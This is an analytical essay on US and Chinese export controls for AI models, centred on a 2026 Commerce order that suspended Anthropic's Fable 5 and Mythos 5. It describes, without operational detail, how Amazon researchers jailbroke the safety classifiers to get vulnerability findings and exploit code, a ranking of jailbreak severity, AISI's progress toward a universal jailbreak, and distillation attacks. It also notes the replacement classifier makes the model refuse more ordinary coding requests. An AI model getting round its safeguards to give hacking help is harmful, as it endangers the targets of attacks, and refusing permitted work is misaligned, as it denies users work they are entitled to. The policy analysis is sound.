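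The second opinion, from 2011, concerned foreign technicians who maintain a cloud provider's systems and might see a customer's controlled data. According to the National Law Review, the provider makes no deemed export in that case because it is not the exporter of the customer's data. Nixon Peabody (2011) complained that the first two opinions addressed only a few scenarios and left the burden of compliance with users.

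The third opinion covers the situation closest to a hosted AI model, because the provider supplied the program as well as the computer. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that there is "no export of software" when a foreigner uses software on an American server without downloading it. But it added that there might be an export of technology, which leaves room for the narrower argument about a model's answers.

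These opinions are good evidence of how BIS understood the law, and Mayer Brown notes that companies relied on them widely. They are less conclusive about AI, because the company in the 2009 case could not see what its customers ran, whereas an AI provider trains the model, sees the requests and shapes the answers. BIS also warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. BIS may change its position, but a company that has followed its published advice for 17 years can reasonably expect a public explanation first.

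Under a limit in the 2009 opinion, an American may not provide even an uncontrolled service while knowing that it will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that it will. A provider that spots a customer designing a nerve agent therefore already has a legal duty to stop helping, whether or not access is an export. The provision does not mention hacking, which leaves a gap.

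### A bill and a rule on remote access

Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would add "remote access" to the activities BIS can regulate alongside exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations, including the risk and the likely economic effects, but would not need their approval.

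The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* lists no action after 13 January. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. Like the bills on frontier models, the House bill will lapse unless it passes by 3 January 2027.

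Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power now, since Congress would have little need to grant a power BIS already had. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), the sponsors' description of the bill, supports this reading by stating that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access". But legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency arguably has already, and a bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant. The wording of the 2018 act and BIS's own opinions are better reasons to doubt that the act covers remote access.

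In November 2026, BIS restricted some remote access without this bill. The rule that removed 4E091 also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule still controls the chip, but if a data centre in Dubai, for example, starts serving such customers later, the change of use can require a licence even though the chips have not moved. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

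The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia B200 chip performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 36,000. About 333 B200s would reach the limit, and South Korea's A.X K2 was due to train on 512.

The law firm Wiley judges that the interim final rule narrows the position BIS took in 2009 without overturning it (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The rule deals with customers who rent computing power. It does not bring back a classification for models, and it leaves open whether querying someone else's model is an export.

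### Four test cases

The table compares three possible meanings of "export". Under the first, a copy of the model has to leave the country. Under the second, a foreigner has to receive controlled know-how. Under the third, a foreigner only has to be able to use the model.

| | A copy leaves | A foreigner receives know-how | A foreigner has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign engineer at a US developer | No | Yes, if the engineer can read weights that count as controlled technology | Yes, even if the engineer only uses the chatbot |
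| US firm's agent calls a hosted model for a foreign client | No | Only if the answer contains controlled know-how | Arguably |
| Download from a public site | Yes, but published weights are generally exempt | Same exemption | Same exemption |
| Foreign model distilled from a US model's answers | No | Only if particular answers contain controlled know-how | Yes for the questions asked, no for the finished model |

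If model weights are controlled technology, letting a foreign engineer work on them in San Francisco fits the ordinary idea of a deemed export quite well. Letting the same engineer ask the finished model a question does not, because the answer reveals little about how the model works. This distinction disappears if access counts as export. Under the Remote Access Security Act's definition, a foreigner in San Francisco who used a server in Oregon would be accessing it remotely, but an American in Beijing would not. Providers would therefore need to know every user's nationality, although BIS said in 2009 that cloud companies did not have to ask for it.

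Agents make even that check unreliable. Suppose an American consultancy runs an AI agent that sends hundreds of requests to a hosted model and then emails a report to a client in Brazil. The model's provider sees only an American customer. The client gets much of the benefit but never connects to the model. BIS anticipated intermediaries in its November chip rule, which covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power, but the bill's definition of remote access has no similar wording. If regulators interpret that definition to include the client, the consultancy is the only party that can comply, since it alone knows who the work is for.

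Making software available for download abroad normally counts as exporting it, but the Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2009 that publicly available software is not subject to the regulations, and 4E091 left out open weights. A foreigner can therefore download a complete, permanent copy of an open-weight model without a licence, but might need a licence to ask a closed model a single question if access counts as export. Reddie's practical reason for excluding open weights is that nobody can contain them after publication. That justifies not controlling copies that are already public, but it doesn't justify exempting the decision to publish. A rule could require a licence for the first publication of a model's weights if the model tested above some level of capability, though this would raise free-speech objections in an American court.

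Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that the new model picks up some of the old one's abilities. No weights move, and few of the answers would be subject to export controls on their own. The Diffusion Rule's provision on modified models would not have helped much either, since a distilled model is a new set of weights rather than an altered copy. Counting access as export would cover the queries, but the copying may be largely done by the time a provider notices a pattern in them. Members of Congress have instead proposed a bill that would have the government's standards agency advise companies on countering distillation campaigns by foreign rivals (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

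### What each meaning offers safety oversight

If a model counts as exported when a copy of its weights leaves the country, export control lets the state stop the model when stopping it matters most, because a transfer of weights is hard to reverse. It can also protect weights against theft, as the Diffusion Rule tried to do with its storage conditions. But it produces almost no information about the model. An exporter could determine whether 4E091 applied by counting operations, without running any safety tests, and a developer that kept its weights in the country did not need to apply for a licence.

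Controlling know-how gives the state influence over who sees the inside of a model. This may prevent espionage, but it can easily harm independent scrutiny. Many of the people who can find faults in a frontier model are foreigners, including foreign researchers at American universities and testers at Britain's AISI. A licence requirement that covered them without exception would leave fewer people to check the developer's work. An exception for vetted safety researchers would be easy to administer, because BIS already knows how to set conditions for named recipients.

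Counting foreign access to a model as an export offers the most to safety oversight, but this definition is also the easiest to misuse. It lets a government stop a service that has already launched, and a licence could require the provider to test the model, check its customers, keep logs and report incidents. The proposed Cloud Security Act would get some of that reporting without a licence. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

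But export control sorts users by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. An American criminal could keep using a hacking tool that a Danish hospital's security team had lost access to. If the model's safeguards are faulty, they are faulty for every user, and a safety regulator would want them repaired. A government that can restrict only foreigners has a reason to do that instead of requiring the repair.

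The control would also be more useful for oversight if developers knew what triggered it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could list the technical features that concern it under 0Y521, a temporary classification for items that do not yet have a permanent one. Every developer would then know in advance which models need a licence, which is not possible when the control depends on a private letter or a classified hacking benchmark.

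## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a specific company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered the AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours no customer anywhere could use either. Officials had often sent such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but they had never used export controls to restrict access to a model.

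### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Anthropic launched both on 9 June, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding software weaknesses. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the general public and relied partly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like dangerous hacking.

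Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set these to block many requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this group of requests a "safety margin" and uses it to rank jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak only gets the model to answer requests within the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Much of the later argument was about which kind Amazon had found.

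Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also develops its own models. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

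Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick required a licence to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in California. American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Peter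 Swire, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that this may have been exactly what the government wanted.

### How access returned

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day for the next two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence, his legal authority and what it would take to end the controls.

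Lutnick then relaxed the order in two further letters. The table shows who needed a licence after each one.

| | 12 June | 26 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign users of Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence |
| Foreign users of Mythos 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed, except for foreign staff of approved organizations | No licence |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed only for Fable 5 | No licence |

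The approved list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The 26 June letter let Anthropic's foreign staff work on Mythos 5 again, but by its wording they still needed a licence for Fable 5, the model whose safeguards needed repair.

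On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse ordinary coding and debugging requests more often, and Fable 5 passes these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also made three commitments, which Lutnick listed in his letter: to find and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government tests. Some of this work was already under way. But Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic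 fail to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters. Because the commitments covered future releases, the order gave the government leverage over later models as well as the original two.

### Two accounts of the bypass

The administration objected to both the flaw and Anthropic's response to it. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, said Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had refused to fix a flaw that could enable the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" and said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, which drew on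 Politico's reporting.

Anthropic's side disputes nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything and that officials had given it no details to work with. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. Officials said the company told them he was at a wellness retreat, but the source said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

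The government and Anthropic also disagree about the release. An official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. Both statements could be true, since Anthropic said publicly at launch that it probably could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

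Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter, writing that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a related fear that China might copy Mythos by distillation. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that the report of access by a China-linked group rests on a single source, and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

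A faulty safeguard and a leak to China require different remedies, because a better classifier would not stop an approved customer from passing access to Beijing. The new classifier addressed the first problem, and the 26 June list of approved organizations addressed the second. Without a public explanation, it is hard to tell which problem mattered more to Lutnick.

Anthropic has published much better evidence about the fault than the government has. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released on the evening of the shutdown, said that the demonstration the company had seen turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude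 Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its results.

The comparison with weaker models does not settle the matter. Without its safeguards, Haiku has only modest hacking ability, whereas the model behind Fable's safeguards could, by Anthropic's description, find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials therefore needed to know whether someone could extend Amazon's method to reach those abilities. Anthropic says that the method exposed none of them, and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards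 were "extraordinarily strong".

At about the time of the launch, the head of red-teaming at Britain's AISI said its testers had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, according to The Stack. This was a better reason for concern than Amazon's report. Anthropic's statement that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak was accurate, but AISI's progress made it less reassuring.

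### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Regulation 744.22(b) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Applying either provision here depends on the disputed idea that giving someone access to a hosted model exports it.

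Section 4817(b)(2) requires consultation between agencies and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology for control. In their letter, the members of Congress asked whether the department had done both and, if not, why it thought it could skip them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Lutnick sent his letter the day after Jassy's call, which left almost no time for consultation or notice. The word "interim" suggests that Congress expected some urgency, but the government would have to explain how it can impose an interim control before identifying the technology.

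Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also objects that Fable 5 may fall under the exemption for widely disseminated software. There was an export to control only if letting people use Fable 5 amounts to releasing it, and in that case Anthropic had already released it to the public before the letter arrived. Customers never received a copy they could pass on, however, which weakens the argument. It also barely applies to Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

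Regulation 744.22(b) is a better match for the danger that Lutnick described. Mayer Brown accepts that public information about the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the order was too broad for it, because the regulation concerns specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and Lutnick restricted all foreigners.

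The government could reply that a control limited to listed countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer might sign up through a front company in Singapore or a cooperative partner in a friendly country. That would justify checking foreign customers everywhere, but it is a much weaker reason for barring a British government laboratory or a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic had already hired.

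Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal basis "facially plausible" the day before the letter became public. But he thought a ban on all foreign access, unlike a control on weights, would need the further justification that the safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers. The legal case therefore depends on the technical dispute, on which the government published no evidence.

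Another statute might not have worked better. The sanctions laws can cover services as well as goods, and the Treasury already restricts the supply of some cloud services to Russia. But those laws bar controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

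Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export control act, and that the order breached the sanctions laws' protection for informational materials. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, and planned to seek an injunction suspending the order during the case. The Administrative Procedure Act claim was difficult because the export control act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review. Legion's best chance was probably to show that Lutnick had no power to issue the order.

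The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). That was sensible for Legion, since an injunction would have given it nothing it did not already have. But it leaves the government free to use the same theory against another model, and the next challenger will have to start over.

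Anthropic had reasons to negotiate instead. It was already suing over the Pentagon's supply chain designation, it had filed confidentially to go public, and it needed Lutnick's agreement to get its best models back quickly. When asked about Legion's suit, Anthropic repeated its earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration".

### The order as safety oversight

The order showed that the US government can stop a hosted model faster than any other body has. Access ended less than five hours after the letter. The European Commission has a clearer legal power to recall a model but has not had occasion to show that it can act that quickly. The letter worked because Anthropic held the only copies that mattered. A similar order about Kimi K2.7, which could find the same vulnerabilities, would have had no effect in China.

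Incident reporting was also quick, but improvised. Amazon found a fault two days after launch, and senior officials learned of it at once through a chief executive's telephone call to Treasury Secretary Bessent. A graduate student who found the same fault would not have had that access. Amazon is also an awkward substitute for a formal reporting channel because it has mixed interests as an investor, a supplier and a rival developer. Anthropic has since opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks, and has promised to tell the government about significant ones.

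The order improved testing. CAISI examined the new safeguards before the controls ended, and the government will see future safeguards earlier. But Anthropic says American officials and AISI had already spent many hours attacking Fable 5 before its release. If CAISI had found the safeguards strong, someone in the government should have been able to tell Lutnick on the Friday afternoon how Amazon's result compared with its own.

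Disclosure was the weakest part. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. The letter gave no specific description of the danger, even to Anthropic. Most public information about the fault comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from minimizing it. The exact terms of Anthropic's commitments to the government also remain undisclosed, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

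This silence left room for suspicion about motives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that nobody had explained why Anthropic alone received such an order, and that some people connected it with the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied any link, according to Tom's Hardware. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by publicly celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The quick settlement is evidence that the order was not simply revenge. But a published reason and a standard applied to every company would have been much better evidence than Sacks's word.

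No such standard existed. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, but did not define that level. Hoefer describes two rules the government might have been following. The first restricts a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. The second restricts any model that has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence succeeds under the first rule but is almost irrelevant under the second, which could apply to nearly every frontier model.

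Anthropic is now drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. It includes Hoefer's first rule, which suits Anthropic, and a developer should not score its own model. Still, the criteria are good, and CAISI could adopt them and publish the score at which it would recommend a suspension.

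Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but not what would justify granting one. Anthropic had no independent official to appeal to. Lutnick's letter of 30 June also contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no promise of notice or a hearing. Spencer Fane, which makes this criticism, represented Legion, but the omission is plain. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by SC Magazine UK, contrasts the episode with semiconductor controls, which generally give companies known restrictions that they can plan around.

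### Foreign staff and outside testers

As Rozenshtein pointed out, a ban on foreign employees could exclude researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic does not publish how many of its staff are foreign nationals. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not affect, so that figure overstates the share of researchers the order excluded. Anthropic built the new classifier within the 18 days, but for the first two weeks some of its staff could not legally work on the model.

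The ban on employees may have been deliberate. According to Just Security's article, The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the 2 June executive order after companies objected. Lutnick's letter briefly imposed such a ban at one company.

A narrower method was available in technology control plans, which defence contractors and chip companies have long used to set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Just Security recommends that AI companies check staff more thoroughly the more sensitive their access is. Most staff would need only basic screening, while those who could copy the weights or switch off safeguards would need much closer checks. Companies would also log the prompts sent to their internal models and the responses. This would protect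 better against spies than a ban based on nationality, since an American citizen can also steal weights.

The order cut off AISI's access while it was evaluating the models. Its testers had reported progress towards the kind of universal jailbreak that would have made the government's fears much more serious. AISI did not regain access on 26 June because the organizations approved that day were American. Officials arguably had less reason to exclude AISI than any other foreign user.

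The damage may have lasted longer than the order. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access for pre-release testing, although similar American organizations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Anthropic had an obvious reason to be careful about sharing a new model with a foreign government, because it had recently lost its best models for 18 days and its access to foreign markets depended on Lutnick's continued approval. However, the decision may have had a commercial or practical reason instead.

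### Did urgency justify a blunt tool?

Officials had to decide on 12 June without knowing whether Amazon's method would lead to anything worse. If it did, criminals and foreign intelligence services might have used a public model to attack banks or power companies, and no later order could have undone the damage. As Hoefer writes, "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". A mistaken suspension, by contrast, would have cut off access to two models for some weeks, while Anthropic's other models stayed online.

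The executive order of 2 June gave officials no power to stop a release, and Congress had passed no law designed for that purpose. An is-informed letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is just the kind of civilian product with military uses that they exist to govern. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily before they forced it to. The company agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

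This is a good defence of a short suspension, though it understates the harm a mistake could do. Most users of Mythos 5 were defenders. Mozilla had used an earlier version to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which it then fixed, so taking such a tool away from defenders is also a security risk. The nationality rule is harder to defend as an emergency measure, because it did not cover American hackers. The suspension dealt with the danger Amazon had reported, but only because Anthropic went further than Lutnick's order required.

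Urgency also became a weaker explanation each day. On Friday evening officials had no time to write a careful public explanation. By Monday Anthropic's engineers were in the Commerce Department, and officials could have published a summary of the fault without helping attackers. That week they could also have exempted Anthropic's staff and AISI with the kind of letter they later used for the 100 American organizations. A law could preserve the government's speed by allowing an emergency suspension of a few days that applies to users of every nationality and lapses unless officials give their reasons to the company and a judge.

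## China's controls on sending models abroad

Under draft controls that Chinese officials published in October 2026, foreigners could keep using the most advanced Chinese models online, but a developer would need a licence to give them a copy. The American order of June, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using two models that never left American servers.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which manages the country's technology export controls, wrote the draft with the Ministry of Science and Technology. MOFCOM says it wants to prevent misuse of AI. Chinese trade experts also describe the draft as a way to protect the country's technological lead, and the two aims sometimes require different rules.

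### The talks with AI companies

By early July, MOFCOM had spent about a month discussing possible limits on overseas access to AI models with Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three people familiar with the talks, lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the start-up behind the GLM models, among those present. Officials brought up limiting access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including some unreleased ones. Two sources said the scope was undecided and the limits might cover only future models.

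One source said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national security offence, and restricting who can fund AI start-ups. Officials from the state planning agency, which in April had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, also attended the meetings.

Reuters could not find out how limits on models would work. For a hint, it pointed to a roundtable in May at which Chinese legal experts discussed rules for open-source AI. According to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, they proposed three tiers:

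- a simple filing for basic open-source tools
- a security review for more advanced technology
- no public release, or domestic use only, for the most sensitive frontier models

Reuters is more specific than FDD about where the tiered controls came from and is probably right. FDD treats them as the ministry's own proposal. The middle tier would have mattered most for safety oversight because officials would have had to examine a model before its weights left the country.

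The sources also said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Claude Mythos might find weaknesses in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China. Keeping Chinese models in the country would not protect anyone from an American one, but the worry may have taught officials how valuable such a model is. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, has said that China needs its own Mythos. FDD gives a different but compatible explanation, that Beijing was becoming uneasy about the hacking abilities of its own AI sector.

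Later in July, the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM was also consulting chip companies. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) describes possible controls on all three.

### The draft catalogue

MOFCOM used an existing list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. As MOFCOM (商务部, 2025) explained at the previous revision, nobody may export a technology on the banned list, and exporting one on the restricted list requires a licence. Companies can freely export everything else, but they have to register the contract. CSET notes that other laws, not the catalogue, cover how officials decide on a licence.

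MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) published the draft revision on 16 October as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Officials would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The table gives the most important AI entries, as described in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) and *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄 [Xie and Huang], Xinhua, 2026).

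| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data | Ban |
| AI agents for defence, core government work or critical information systems | Ban |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence |
| Models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities | Licence |
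| Designs for AI chips built in stacked layers, and for 3D flash memory | Licence |

The first two bans mainly protect the Chinese state. A model can memorize parts of its training data, so a foreign intelligence service that had the weights could try to extract that data. If the service had a copy of an agent that guards a power grid, it could practise attacks on it for as long as it wanted.

The two hacking entries are closer to what a safety regulator would want. Malicious code that rewrites itself to avoid detection has few legitimate uses, so it makes sense to ban its export. Finding vulnerabilities makes more sense to license, because defenders need to find them before attackers do. But a general-purpose model may have both skills in the same weights. Applying the entries only to specialized hacking tools would miss the models that worry British and American testers, while applying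 them to every model that can write malware could extend the ban to much of China's AI industry.

MOFCOM appears to want the controls to be read narrowly. Its spokesperson said in a question-and-answer session that most entries had specific technical thresholds and that the ministries had consulted research institutes, industry groups and major companies beforehand (CCTV News (央视新闻), *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The spokesperson also told reporters that "the vast majority" of AI technologies would "remain freely exportable" (China Daily, *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*, 2026).

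The ministries took comments until 15 November, with a final version to follow. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports a warning from Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, that Washington might retaliate. It also quotes Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who points out that controls are usually not outright bans.

### Two models, three thresholds

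The 2-trillion-parameter threshold is unusual because Western governments have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's transparency law applies above 10²⁶, as did the US export control on model weights until November. The same model can be above a parameter threshold and below a compute threshold, or the reverse.

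A mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would take 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would take 6 × 400 billion × 42 trillion, or about 1.01 × 10²⁶, operations to train on 42 trillion tokens.

| | Mixture of experts | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2 trillion | 400 billion |
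| Active parameters | 50 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 30 trillion | 42 trillion |
| Training compute | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.01 × 10²⁶ |
| China's size test | Yes | No |
| EU threshold of 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| US threshold of 10²⁶ | No | Yes |

The dense model has a fifth of the larger model's parameters but took 11 times the compute. If the developers had equally good data and methods, the dense model would probably be more capable, and so more dangerous, yet only the larger model meets China's size test.

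A developer could also easily change both results. The first model would cross the EU's threshold if its developer trained it on a little over 33 trillion tokens. Removing a few experts would cut it to 1.9 trillion parameters, so it would no longer meet the size test, probably with little loss of ability. A developer could also distil a large model into a much smaller one.

Parameter count has a practical advantage over training compute: anyone with the file can check it, while officials must rely on the developer's records or a rough estimate to determine compute. The size test also suits an industry that favours mixtures of experts, since a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations might miss models that Beijing considers important. Chan lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max among the models above 2 trillion parameters. But Kimi K3's weights are already public, so a licence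 requirement would come too late for them.

The separate test for world-leading capabilities could cover the dense model. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets as "top-ranked" models. A ranking is a better guide to ability than size is, but it shows how a model compares with others rather than how dangerous it is. For example, a model ranked tenth at hacking could still be able to break into a hospital's computer systems, while the top-ranked translation model could be harmless.

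### What counts as sending a model abroad

US law leaves open whether letting foreigners use a model counts as exporting it. Xie and Huang report the spokesperson as saying that China's controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Using a model through a website does not move the technology, so the controls do not cover it, even if the model is on the restricted list. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) gives the same account in English.

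The table shows how officials would treat a restricted model under the draft.

| How foreigners get the model | Who holds the weights | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Website, app, API or online software | The Chinese company | No control |
| The Chinese company's own cloud abroad | The Chinese company, on foreign soil | Automatic licence possible |
| A foreign customer's own servers | The customer | Ordinary licence |
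| New open-weight release | Anyone | Automatic licence |
| Weights that are already public | Anyone | No control |

An API lets another company's software send requests to the model. The spokesperson also excluded "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device.

The first three rows make good sense as safety policy, because a Chinese provider keeps most of its control over a model on its own servers in Singapore but loses that control when a customer gets the weights. The approach also avoids the worst features of the June order in the United States, because a provider would not need to know its users' nationality and no hospital abroad would lose a service overnight.

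A foreigner could still use a hosted Chinese model to write a cyberattack. Officials would have to rely on the provider to prevent this, and China's domestic tests were not designed to measure hacking ability.

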